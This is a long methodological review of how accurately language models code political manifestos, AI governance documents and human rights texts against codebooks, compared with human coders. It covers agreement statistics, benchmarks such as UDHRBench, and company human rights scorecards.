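The models differed most in how much they inferred. When a manifesto didn't mention an issue, GPT-4o tended to guess a position from the party's general ideology in its summaries, while Claude and Gemini were more likely to note only that the issue was missing. As a result, 9% of the scores based on GPT-4o's summaries were missing, compared with 21% for Claude's and 16% for Gemini's. Those guesses would be errors under a codebook that counts only explicit statements.

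### Matching the original coders

Nakamura and colleagues drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. Thirteen models and three human coders, the researchers themselves, then applied the same yes-or-no codebook to each set. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and nearly every model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the human coders' alpha was 0.28 and the models' ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Only Mistral 7B, the oldest model, did clearly worse.

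The three coders had no training and did not discuss hard cases, so that they would know no more than the models did. The researchers acknowledge that trained coders would probably agree more with one another. The researchers had also reconstructed the codebooks from the published articles. To check whether this mattered, they repeated the comparison on three data sets for which they had detailed codebooks and the original human codes. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, with the categories treated as unordered.

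| Task | Original coders with each other | Recent models with the original coders |
|---|---|---|
| Sort manifesto sentences into economic policy, social policy or neither | 0.45 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6: both about 0.44 |
| Decide whether a sentence is nostalgic | 0.56 | GPT-5.5: 0.54; Gemma 3-27B: 0.57 |
| Sort reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types | Not available (one code per text) | GPT-5.5: 0.64; Claude Opus 4.6: 0.67 |

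In the first row, the models are practically interchangeable with the original coders, but those coders agreed poorly with each other. Researchers commonly look for an alpha of at least 0.8 and treat about 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value. The result supports replacing one such coder with a model, but it doesn't mean that either one's codes are reliable. The third row is more encouraging, because the study's own human coders agreed with the original codes at only 0.46.

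### Policy evaluations and health plans

The Stockholm Environment Institute, a research organisation, has used models on a much larger set of government documents. In *Can AI produce reliable and consistent data analysis?*, Kappe and Dzebo (2025) tested the institute's AI Reader, which uses language models to extract answers from policy documents. The tool was about 85% accurate when measured against their own reading. Repeated runs gave the same or similar answers 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the document.

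*Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation* (Dzebo and Kappe, 2026) covers 2,164 policy evaluations and audits from 116 countries, from which the tool extracted 81,758 summaries. It repeats the 85% figure, which comes from the pilot on four documents. The researchers had also reworded their questions over about ten runs on those same documents, so the figure probably overstates how well the tool does on new ones.

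In the larger project, nine small classifiers assigned the final categories instead of language models, because the researchers wanted cheap, repeatable results. They trained each classifier on hand-labelled summaries to code one aspect of a policy, such as its effectiveness. On summaries kept out of training, the classifiers were right between 79% and 90% of the time, with 67 to 102 test summaries each. The average is again about 85%, but for sorting summaries rather than extracting them. If errors at the two steps were independent, roughly 72% of the final codes would be right (0.85 × 0.85). Checking the final categories against the original documents would measure this accuracy directly.

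*Assessing the Validity and Utility of LLM-Supported Qualitative Analysis* (Ghasri, Liddle and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between models given the same prompts. The study asked 41 questions about each of five long planning documents from England's National Health Service. Two researchers extracted the answers by hand, which took about six hours per document, and three chatbots did it in five to seven minutes. Grok matched or beat the researchers on 83.4% of the answers, ChatGPT on 54.5% and Claude on 37.1%. These figures include partial agreement and cases where only the model had found relevant evidence, so they aren't ordinary accuracy figures. The researchers checked those extra finds and none was invented. Kappe and Dzebo, who instructed their tool to give page references and direct quotations, saw no invented facts either.

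### Where models fell short

In 2023, Pangakis and Wolken had GPT-4 repeat 27 coding tasks from 11 data sets and scored it on 1,000 texts per task. The median accuracy was 0.85 and the median F1 was 0.71, but on nine of the tasks either precision or recall was below 0.5. Results varied widely even within one data set. On a collection of political speeches, F1 was 0.81 for one task and 0.26 for another, so a good result on one indicator was weak evidence of a good result on another. Rewriting the prompts after reviewing the errors helped only slightly.

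Halterman and Keith tested whether models apply the everyday meaning of a category's name and ignore the codebook's definition. In one test, they replaced the names of the Pakistani violence categories with meaningless ones such as "LABEL 1". In another, they shuffled the names so that each was paired with another category's definition. A coder who follows the definitions should do as well as with the original names, but the two models they tested did worse. They also added a rule that a category does not apply to a text that mentions an elephant, and the models often failed to follow it.

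One model labelled a promise to spend more on education as support for welfare, although the codebook's entry for welfare excludes education. A model could similarly rely on the ordinary meaning of "remedy" and code a promise in a company's AI policy to "remedy software defects promptly" as a commitment to people whose rights the company has harmed.

Those models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored much better on the same Pakistani codebook, which suggests that the problem has shrunk. But Nakamura and colleagues kept each name with its own definition, so a model could still have scored well by relying on the names. A project can test its own codebook by shuffling the names among the definitions and recoding a few dozen texts. This test matters most for rights terms that have both a legal meaning and a looser everyday one, such as "due diligence"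 and "discrimination".

Models do worse on harder material. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures and asked about 115 features, such as whether the ritual was a funeral and how intense it was. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B had the highest average F1, 0.41, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.39. The models did best on concrete features that the texts state outright, such as dancing, and worst on features that require inference, such as psychological discomfort.

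Two people coded every text for six further features, all about people moving or vocalising together. The models tended to do worse on the features where the two coders disagreed more (r = 0.61, based on only six features). Even on the easiest feature, singing in unison, the best model's F1 was 0.75, while the human coders' kappa was 0.92. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that unclear texts don't explain all the errors.

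The human coders often missed behaviours but seldom recorded ones that weren't there, whereas most of the models over-reported. Over-reporting would inflate a human rights scorecard, because each wrong "yes" gives a company a point. Goodall and colleagues used short definitions without worked examples, and newer models would probably do better, but the pattern is worth checking for in any project.

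### What separates good results from bad

Boundary cases in the codebook make a large difference. When Parikh had six models code chat transcripts, their kappa with the reference codes rose from 0.68–0.81 under an early set of rules to 0.84–0.91 under a fully developed codebook. Parikh wrote both the codebook and the reference codes, so the gain mainly shows that the codebook conveyed its author's judgement, which is its purpose. Lupo, Magnusson and colleagues (2023) studied how public policy documents describe fathers in *Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs*, and likewise found that the best prompt contained the same detailed codebook that human coders receive.

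A definition alone isn't enough. Halterman and Keith removed different combinations of parts from the Pakistani codebook and measured the F1 of Mistral-7B. Three of the versions they tested gave these results:

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full codebook, with clarifications and examples | 0.53 |
| Category names only | 0.29 |
| Names and one-sentence definitions | 0.20 |

A longer codebook doesn't guarantee better coding. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, a fuller codebook raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The useful additions are probably those that settle cases coders have disagreed on. For a remedy indicator, that could mean a rule on whether a customer complaints form counts, with an example of a form that does and one that doesn't.

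Long documents cause both missed positions and false matches. A model can miss a position stated in two sentences of a 150-page manifesto. When Benoit and colleagues had models score whole manifestos instead of summaries, the results were worse and many more scores were missing. Length also gives a model more chances to find something that looks like a match. Goodall and colleagues found that the odds of correctly marking a feature as absent fell by 42% for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of document length.

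Working in two steps helps with both errors, but summarizing first is risky for commitments because a summary can turn "we aim to provide remedy where appropriate" into "the company provides remedy". It is safer to have the model first copy out every passage relevant to an indicator, with some surrounding text, and then code those passages. File quality also matters. After Dzebo and Kappe cleaned the text of their documents and extracted tables and figures separately, the average number of summaries per document rose from 21 to 35.

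Rare categories are hard to code and hard to test. In four of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were "yes". The human coders agreed on more than 85% of those texts, yet alpha was below 0.45. With 100 texts, changing one code can shift alpha considerably. If 10% of AI policies promise remedy, a random sample of 100 will contain about ten such promises, too few to show whether a model can recognise them. As with the reference documents, a project can add texts that contain the rare commitment, but it should report those results separately.

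Models often find most of the rare cases but also mark some documents as cases when they aren't. GPT-4's recall was higher than its precision in 20 of Pangakis and Wolken's 27 tasks, and they suggest using a model as a first filter and having people check everything it marks "yes". In the invented example of 200 policies, people would read 40 policies instead of 200. They would remove the 24 false commitments but would not see the four that the model had missed, so they should also read a sample of the policies marked "no".

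Choosing among many categories is harder for language models than answering a yes-or-no question. Halterman and Keith's small models had F1 scores of only 0.14 to 0.21 when choosing among the Manifesto Project's 142 labels. In the ritual study, the odds of correctly detecting a feature were 90% lower when there were several possible answers than when the feature was either present or absent. An indicator scored 0, 1 or 2 for a missing, weak or strong commitment may therefore work better as two yes-or-no questions, whether there is a commitment and whether any condition limits it.

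The evidence is mixed on whether a model should answer several coding questions in one prompt or each one separately. Goodall and colleagues found that coding related features together raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.07 for most models. Sunkavalli found that scores given together tended to follow a shared general impression. Halterman and Keith saw no gain from testing each category separately. Their categories were mutually exclusive, so a model needs to see "drone assassination" to know that a drone strike isn't an ordinary "assassination". Rights indicators are usually independent of each other, so asking about them separately loses little, and a project can compare both methods on its hand-coded sample.

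### Whether human disagreement is a ceiling

Many of these studies treat agreement between people as the highest score a model could reach. Strictly, it isn't. Suppose two coders each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 85% of the time, their errors are independent, and half of the answers are "yes". They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

That gives a kappa of 0.49. A model that was always right would agree with either coder 85% of the time, for a kappa of 0.70. A model that made as many errors as each coder, independently of them, would also score 0.49. So a model that matches human agreement may be about as error-prone as the coders, and a more accurate model can exceed it, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 appear to have done on the Pakistani reports. The calculation fails if the coders share a misreading, because their agreement would then overstate their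 accuracy, and a model that read the text correctly would appear wrong.

Human disagreement also depends on the codebook. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, three human coders decided whether advice to American leaders during Cold War crises discussed the adversary's domestic politics. Their alpha was about 0.27. The researchers then rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases, and the humans and models coded the same texts again. The human coders' alpha rose to 0.64, and several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Some of the human gain may come from familiarity, since the coders had written the new rules themselves. But the models had no memory of the first round, and most of the recent ones improved too. Two of the smallest, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse with the longer instructions.

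Even experts disagree about some texts. The researchers also recruited specialists with doctorates to code 20 texts from each of two studies, one on climate security and one on the World Bank's loan conditions. The specialists agreed 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed with each other. Where the models disagreed, the specialists agreed only 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance on a yes-or-no question. This supports sending the texts on which models disagree to human readers, although doing so won't reveal mistakes that all the models share.

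Low agreement between human coders should first raise doubts about the indicator. A project can have two people code a pilot sample, list the cases where they differ, add a rule for each kind of case, and test the new rules on fresh documents. If agreement rises, the codebook was the problem. If it stays low, even a strong model can only apply one contested reading more consistently, so the project should drop the indicator, narrow it, or publish the share of documents on which coders differ.

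Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing every unclear text into one category can raise agreement while making the measure less valid. Narrowing the question can have the same effect. Almost all readers would agree on whether a policy names an office responsible for human rights, but a company can name an office and give it nothing to do.

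## Tests on AI policy documents and on human rights material

The most useful study for judging these scores would have a model score AI policies against a rights framework and compare the results with the codes of trained people. A brief search found no such study. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which models code AI policies and company reports against lists of AI risks or safety activities, and from studies in which models apply the Universal Declaration or human rights law to chatbot answers, social media posts and invented scenarios.

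### Companies' statements about AI risk

The closest match is *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which coded 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest companies against the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository. About two fifths of the documents were annual reports, and the rest included sustainability reports, corporate policies and AI principles. A few of the risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, correspond to rights in the Universal Declaration, but most do not, such as companies racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety.

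The coding took four steps:

1. A program searched the documents for 165 terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "human oversight", and extracted the surrounding text, which produced 7,085 passages.
2. GPT-5.2 decided whether each passage acknowledged any AI risk, meaning that the company recognised that the risk exists or matters.
3. If so, the model picked one or more of the 24 risks and copied out a supporting quotation.
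4. A person went through the model's codes for each company and each risk, with the quotations and original documents at hand, and made the final decision.

To check the model, people independently coded a sample of 500 passages. On whether a passage acknowledged any risk, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human coder, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between two human coders. For the choice of risks, the researchers divided the number of risks that both coders picked by the number that either picked. If one coder marks discrimination and privacy and the other marks privacy and fraud, they score one third. Average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a human coder, and from 0.48 to 0.64 between two human coders.

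This is good evidence that a recent model can code company documents on AI about as consistently as people can. The result also depends on which person the model is compared with, since a project with a single human coder could have reported 0.64 or 0.88 for the same model. The lowest human figure, 0.43, suggests that even the question "does this passage acknowledge a risk?" needs a more detailed rule.

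The last step is better at removing false codes than at adding missed ones, because the reviewer started from the model's codes. If a company described a risk without using any of the 165 terms, the passage never reached the model. Such omissions could affect the study's main finding that 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk.

A company can acknowledge a risk without making a commitment. For example, a bank that warns its investors that biased software could lead to lawsuits has acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but it hasn't promised its customers anything.

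*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) uses a model to code AI risk in companies' annual reports, and its results vary with how much inference the coding allows. The classifier grades how clearly a passage attributes a risk to AI. The top grade requires explicit causal language in the same statement, while the lower grades cover attributions that are weak or that the reader has to infer. In 2025, 41.2% of reports contained a passage with any of these grades, but only 30.3% contained one with the top grade. About a quarter of the reports that count under the looser rule therefore drop out under the stricter one.

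### Comparing safety policies topic by topic

Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested models on policy documents from governments and international organisations. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) automated the crosswalk, a table that lines up two documents under the same headings. The 15 headings came from the institute's map of AI safety activities, and one covers the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

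ChatGPT-5.2 first extracted the activities described in ten documents and assigned each to a heading. Five other models then summarised and compared the documents in pairs, rating their similarity under each heading from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). Each pair matched the research agenda of the United Kingdom's AI institute with another text, such as South Korea's AI law or a French strategic review.

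The five models gave noticeably different ratings for the same prompt and extracted activities. Their ratings differed most on watermarking and other ways of identifying AI-generated content. Semitsu and colleagues conclude that relying on one model risks building its biases into the comparison, and recommend combining several models.

Three AI safety researchers then rated two of the pairs, which compared the British agenda with the 2023 US executive order on AI and with the 2025 *America's AI Action Plan*. The models' ratings differed from theirs by between 1 and 2 points on average. Semitsu and colleagues describe the experts as in high agreement, with standard deviations generally within 1, but the published ratings show slightly less agreement. All three experts were within a point of each other on 19 of the 30 ratings, and their highest and lowest scores were two or three points apart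 on the other 11. For international cooperation in the Action Plan, they gave 4, 5 and 2.

In the published ratings, two experts differed by about 0.8 points on average, so the models were further from the experts than the experts were from each other. A program that rated everything 2 without reading the documents would have been only 1.1 points from the experts on average, so a model with an average gap between 1 and 2 may have done no better.

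The average gap can also make a useful model look bad. If a model ranked the topics exactly as the experts did but rated each one a point too high, its gap would be 1, and subtracting a point from each rating would remove the error. A correlation would show whether the models were consistently off in this way or were closer to guessing.

There are several reasons not to generalise from these results:

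- The experts did not work from the documents alone. They received the activities that ChatGPT-5.2 had extracted, along with machine-written summaries and comparisons. This probably made their ratings more alike, and it means that the test could not count activities that the extraction had missed.
- Three people rated two pairs of documents.
- The five models were open-weight systems, and stronger ones were available.
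- The prompt named the six points on the scale but gave no detailed rules or worked examples. Semitsu and colleagues think this explains much of the gap.

The last point is the most relevant to a human rights scorecard. If an indicator rated the strength of a commitment from 0 to 5, with one or two words describing each point, a model would be just as free to choose its own scale. Semitsu and colleagues recommend using their tool to draft comparisons for people to review.

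### A map of a thousand governance documents

The largest project of this kind uses AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). AGORA holds laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI, most of them American and many only proposed. Its team selects documents, annotates them and checks the annotations using both manual and automated steps. The team labels each document with its own scheme of risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance and areas of application.

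The MIT AI Risk Initiative has used language models to add codes to this archive. For the pilot, described in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues worked with CSET researchers to code more than 950 documents for the same 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues used, and for industry sector and other features. They first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announces an April 2026 update covering more than 1,000 documents. CSET's notices of the two releases don't include agreement figures.

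Six documents may be enough to choose between models, but they are too few to show how well the chosen model codes uncommon subjects. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed the codes for 684 federal documents. The model identified concentration of power, one of the 24 risks, in only 21 of them. A random sample of six documents from this set would include none of those 21 about 83% of the time.

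The update also changed the scale. According to the Substack newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the project replaced a five-point scale with a more reliable three-point one and revised its prompts to reduce overconfident scoring. Hung and colleagues give the three points:

| Score | Meaning for a risk |
|---|---|
| 1 (none) | The document does not mention the risk |
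| 2 (minimal) | A brief mention of no more than a few sentences, with no specific measures |
| 3 (good) | Comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more |

Merging neighbouring points raises agreement because it removes the distinctions that coders find hardest. A rights project that used the three points as a scale of missing, weak and strong commitments would partly be measuring length. "The police shall not use facial recognition in public places" is an absolute ban, but because it is only one sentence it would probably score 2, while a page of procedures for approving the same technology could score 3.

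The project's own warning about bias matters more for rights scoring. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* page reports that the model tends to credit a document with covering a risk when the text contains governance language. To prevent this, the codebook requires a document to explain how oversight bodies might fail, not just describe them, before it counts as covering the risk of "governance failure". CSET lists governance failure as one of the three most covered risks in the pilot. This bias would produce that result, but the risk may also be common in documents about governance.

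The same tendency would inflate a human rights score. Many AI policies use the language of due diligence and remedy, describing an ethics board, regular audits and a channel for raising concerns. Such a policy may still promise nothing to anyone the company harms. Checking a sample of the model's "yes" codes would catch this if the reader looks at what the text promises rather than whether it is on topic.

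Hung and colleagues' appendix also contains a clerical error. It gives the definition of cyberattacks and weapons under the name "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", and the definition of fraud under the name for cyberattacks, so a reader can't tell from the table which count belongs to which risk. If a prompt contained the same error, the codes would depend on whether the model followed the names or the definitions. Halterman and Keith tested which of the two models follow by shuffling them.

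The MIT AI Risk Initiative says its classification has been evaluated for reliability, but a systematic validation study is still under way, and the team uses spot-checks in the meantime. It presents the scores as a guide to broad patterns rather than precise measurements, so using the map to rank individual documents goes beyond its intended use.

### Judging chatbot answers against the Universal Declaration

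*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the studies that use a rights framework. The researchers wrote 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration and put them to the chatbots ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Fanar, Qatar's national model. Two annotators divided the 4,496 answers between them and labelled each as aligned with the Declaration, partially aligned, misaligned or not applicable. Each then labelled 135 answers from the other's share. They agreed on 81.9% of these 270 answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.80.

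A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With the weights used here, confusing "aligned" with "partially aligned" counts a quarter as much as confusing "aligned" with "misaligned". An unweighted kappa, which treats all disagreements equally, would be roughly 0.7.

The two annotators also wrote the questions, so they probably shared a view of what the Declaration requires. One question was whether police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily because of crime statistics. Three chatbots answered yes, and the annotators labelled those answers misaligned because heavier patrols can produce the arrests that seem to justify them. Other human rights specialists might accept such patrols under some conditions. High agreement between the two annotators shows that they applied their standard consistently, but not that other experts would share it.

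Raad and colleagues then gave the answers to four models, including GPT-4o-mini and smaller versions of Gemini and Grok, and asked them to label each answer as aligned or misaligned. GPT-4o-mini did best when its prompt included four worked examples, with a weighted F1 of 89.8% (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, weighted by how common each label is). The published counts imply a kappa of about 0.77 with the human labels.

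That test left out every answer that the annotators had labelled partially aligned. The researchers examined 711 of these borderline answers separately, about one in six of the answers that the models had to judge. The models could choose only "aligned" or "misaligned", so neither choice was correct, but their choices show which way each one leans:

| Judge | Share of borderline answers called misaligned | The same, with four worked examples |
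|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 53% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47% | 41% |
| Fanar | 9% | 24% |

GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Grok did almost equally well on the clear answers, with weighted F1 scores of 88% to 90%, but differed by 15 to 18 points on the borderline ones. This fits the simple model of a coder's lean, in which a lean changes few clear codes and many doubtful ones. Worked examples changed all four models' results but not their order. The models' own leanings on rights may contribute to the differences, as Samway and colleagues have measured such leanings in other models.

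Fanar's safety filter also blocked requests to judge about a third of the clear answers, disproportionately the misaligned ones. A company's AI principles are unlikely to trigger such a filter, but a government text on policing, weapons or child abuse material might. A project should count refusals separately for each indicator, because a program that treats a refusal as a "no" would lower the scores of documents that discuss the worst abuses.

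### Why accuracy of 91% can mean little

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) had five models answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They then asked GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration or of three regional charters, and took the majority verdict. The prompt included the articles but no rules for what counts as a violation.

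Two of the researchers checked 150 of the answers by hand against the Declaration. They agreed on 88%, and an expert on the Declaration settled the rest. The models' verdicts matched the final labels 91% of the time.

The 91% accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the models found violations in only 12% to 16% of each system's answers. A program that never found a violation would have been right about 86% of the time. If the models and the researchers both found violations in about 14% of the answers, 91% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63, and the researchers' 88% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.50.

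The errors were concentrated in the 18 answers on which the two researchers had disagreed. One dispute was over whether not wanting drug addicts or former fighters as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is a personal preference. Zhou and colleagues report that the models got about 85% of the disputed answers wrong. That can't be exactly right, because it would mean about 15 errors, and an accuracy of 91% implies only 13 or 14 in total. They may have meant that 85% of the errors were on disputed answers. On either reading, the models got most of the disputed answers wrong and almost all the others right.

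### Coding posts about the war in Ukraine

*Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills* (Nemkova, Ubani and Albert, 2025) uses 1,000 posts about real events from public Telegram news channels. Nearly all are in Russian, with a few in Ukrainian, and most are about the war. The task is to decide whether a post refers to a human rights violation. Two trained volunteers, both native speakers of Russian or Ukrainian, coded every post. Their kappa was 0.63, and a specialist settled the 184 posts on which they disagreed.

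The best model, GPT-4, had an F1 of 0.84, with a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.92. These figures imply a kappa of about 0.65 with the final labels, close to the agreement between the volunteers. About half of the posts referred to a violation, so a program that answered "yes" to every post would have had an F1 of 0.68. The small model Llama 3.2 1B had the same F1 in several versions of the test, with a recall of at least 0.97, because it answered "yes" to nearly every post.

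Nemkova and colleagues also separated the posts that the volunteers had agreed on from those they had disputed. GPT-4's F1 was 0.86 on the agreed posts and between 0.62 and 0.65 on the disputed ones in three of four prompt versions. The fourth version's figures for disputed posts repeat those for the agreed posts, which is probably a copying error. Models typically raised false alarms over reports of military activity or protests where a violation was implied but not stated, and they tended to miss indirect references.

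Adding worked examples to GPT-4's English prompt mostly made the model stricter. Precision rose from 0.78 to 0.86 and recall fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so F1 barely changed. In a scorecard, the same change would reduce the number of commitments found without making the codes noticeably more accurate. The models in this study are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better on the clear posts. The drop on disputed posts is more likely to last, since it also appears in Zhou and colleagues' sample and in the specialists' check by Nakamura and colleagues.

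### Legal reasoning about rights

Deciding whether a text mentions torture requires much less legal knowledge than deciding which duty a government has breached. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tests the second kind of judgment with invented scenarios about the right to water. In one, a government spends its budget on industrial projects while the pipes of a poor settlement fall apart. The model has to identify the type of failure, choose the legal rule that applies, rank several rules by relevance and authority, and propose remedies.

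| Model | Identifying the failure (two question types) | Choosing the rule | Ranking the rules | Proposing remedies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% and 71% | 77% | 24% | 63% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 52% and 68% | 72% | 23% | 55% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% and 60% | 77% | 18% | 52% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 39% and 52% | 49% | 3% | 53% | 34% |

The models were better at naming the relevant treaty article than at explaining what had gone wrong. The treaties will have appeared many times in a language model's training data, so a project shouldn't take fluent citation of them as a sign that the model can apply them.

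The test is still rough. Human rights practitioners gave a passing rating to only 73% of the questions on identifying the failure and 63% of those on ranking the rules, so some of the model answers counted as errors may be defensible. Some scenarios could fit several types of failure, so Thais and colleagues reworded the questions to ask which was most present. Three scenarios had no ratings because annotators dropped out.

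The remedy scores are the weakest. A program scored each answer by how closely its wording resembled a list of reference remedies, and the researchers set the pass mark using 40 answers that two people had rated from 1 to 5. When the researchers converted these ratings to pass or fail, the two raters agreed no more than chance would predict (kappa 0.02). Their raw ratings had a correlation of 0.42, so they ranked the answers somewhat alike but disagreed on what was good enough. On answers not used to set the pass mark, the program's kappa with the human verdicts was 0.12.

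A scorecard can use a written list of accepted phrases to settle most cases of whether a company promises to provide remedy. Judging whether the remedy is adequate is harder, because two people reading the same answers may barely agree. Without that agreement, there is no reliable human standard for checking a model's judgments.

### The missing test

The two groups of studies can't simply be added together, because scoring a commitment requires a decision that none of them tests:

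| Study | Texts | What the coder decides |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Company documents | Does the company recognise this AI risk? |
| Semitsu and colleagues | Policy documents on AI safety | How similar are two documents on this topic? |
| Hung and colleagues | US federal documents on AI | How fully does the document cover this risk? |
| Raad and colleagues | Chatbot answers | Does the answer uphold or undermine this right? |
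| Zhou and colleagues | Chatbot answers to a survey | Does the answer violate an article? |
| Nemkova and colleagues | Telegram posts | Does the post refer to a violation? |
| Thais and colleagues | Invented scenarios | Which duty has someone breached, and what should follow? |
| A commitment scorecard | AI policies | Has the author promised to respect this right or remedy harm to it? |

In the last row, the coder has to separate commitments from mentions and from statements of recognition or hope. Detecting torture in a news post, or finding every passage on discrimination in an annual report, does not show that a model can distinguish "we recognise the principles of the Universal Declaration" from "we commit to respect" them. This task may depend more on the skills used to read contracts than on knowledge of human rights law.

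Policies are also probably harder to code than the human rights texts. A Telegram post about the shelling of a hospital is usually blunt, while the lawyers and communications staff who write company policies often choose words that sound like promises but aren't. If models and people both struggle mainly with ambiguous texts, a collection of policies may contain a larger share of difficult cases than any of the rights data sets here.

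The materials for a direct test already exist. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, AGORA is public, and the World Benchmarking Alliance's indicators specify which phrases count as a commitment. Researchers could ask trained people and several models to apply those indicators to the same documents, then report the results for disputed texts separately. If one in ten of the 539 company documents promised remedy, there would be about 54 such documents, enough to estimate the share a model finds with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

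The company collection would need general human rights policies added. Saeri and colleagues kept only annual reports and documents that discuss AI risks or AI governance, so a human rights policy that never mentions AI would be missing. Many companies put their commitment to remedy in these policies, and a test without them would record those companies as having made no such commitment.

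## Scoring projects in use

Several organisations already publish human rights scores for companies and governments. People do the coding in most of these projects, but a language model does it in one of the largest. The projects have different rules for what earns a point, and few publish their coders' error rates.

### Benchmarks of company policies

The World Benchmarking Alliance scores about 100 companies in high-risk sectors for its Corporate Human Rights Benchmark. Besides "commits to respect", its coders accept a policy that "complies with" a standard or that the company drafted "in accordance with" it. They reject commitments that are merely "based on" the standard.

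The Alliance uses only what companies publish, including codes of conduct, annual reports and answers to frequently asked questions. Most of this evidence must be less than three years old at the start of the assessment year, but policies are exempt. A company can earn a point for a ten-year-old policy commitment that is still on its website, but not for a four-year-old account of how it handles complaints.

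Policy commitments carry 5% of the score in the full benchmark but 25% in the core version, where they make up three of the 12 indicators. The Alliance offers the core version to governments, universities and campaign groups. A company with excellent policies and poor practices will score better in the core version. A brief search found no figure for how often the Alliance's researchers agree with each other.

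An earlier project worked with a much newer standard, the UN Guiding Principles. In 2012 and 2013, Salcito and Wielga used the language of the Principles to score how much responsibility companies accepted for respecting rights, carrying out due diligence and providing remedy. They coded the human rights policies of 225 companies in finance, mining, oil and gas, food and drink, clothing, and agribusiness. The sample combined the 20 largest companies in each industry with members of certain industry associations. Donors to NomoGaia, an American think tank that studies companies' human rights duties, paid for the work.

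The Principles were so new that many of the policies referred to the earlier framework instead. A coder who accepted only the new name would have given companies lower scores for having written their policies early.

Companies based in Europe and the Commonwealth scored highest, while American companies scored about as badly as those based in sub-Saharan Africa. Mining and oil companies had the strongest policies, and clothing companies had weaker ones. An industry that has faced many accusations of abuse has more reason to write a careful policy, so this ranking is weak evidence of which industries treat people best. Salcito and Wielga corresponded with companies while they built the database, but there doesn't seem to be a published figure for agreement between coders.

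### Sixteen AI companies and their White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, examines whether 16 companies had published evidence of keeping their voluntary commitments on AI. The companies all signed up to the same eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. These include testing models before release, reporting their limitations, protecting model weights from theft, and researching discrimination and privacy.

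The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt. They collected documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024 and used the AI search service Perplexity to look for more. Two researchers then independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for every score. The whole team discussed each disagreement and settled on a final score.

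The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this agreement substantial, but about half of the final scores are "yes". If each scorer also said "yes" about half the time, kappa is only about 0.51.

The other 117 scores average about seven per company, and each is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's total. Anthropic scored 80.0% and Google 76.7%, a difference of one indicator. The discussions probably improved the scores, but a second team could easily have ranked Google above Anthropic.

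The scoring rules also affect the results:

- **No evidence counts as 0.** A 0 means that the search found no sufficient public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Eleven companies scored 0 on protecting model weights, and some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe.
- **Indicators that don't apply count as 1.** Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce either. The average was 92.2% for all 16 companies but 83.9% for the eight that do make such models.
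- **Contrary conduct doesn't cancel a point.** Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

These choices are defensible, and Wang and colleagues explain each of them. But they mean that a total of 80% tells us only that, for 80% of the indicators, either the company published something suitable or the indicator didn't apply to it. The total doesn't measure how many of its promises the company kept.

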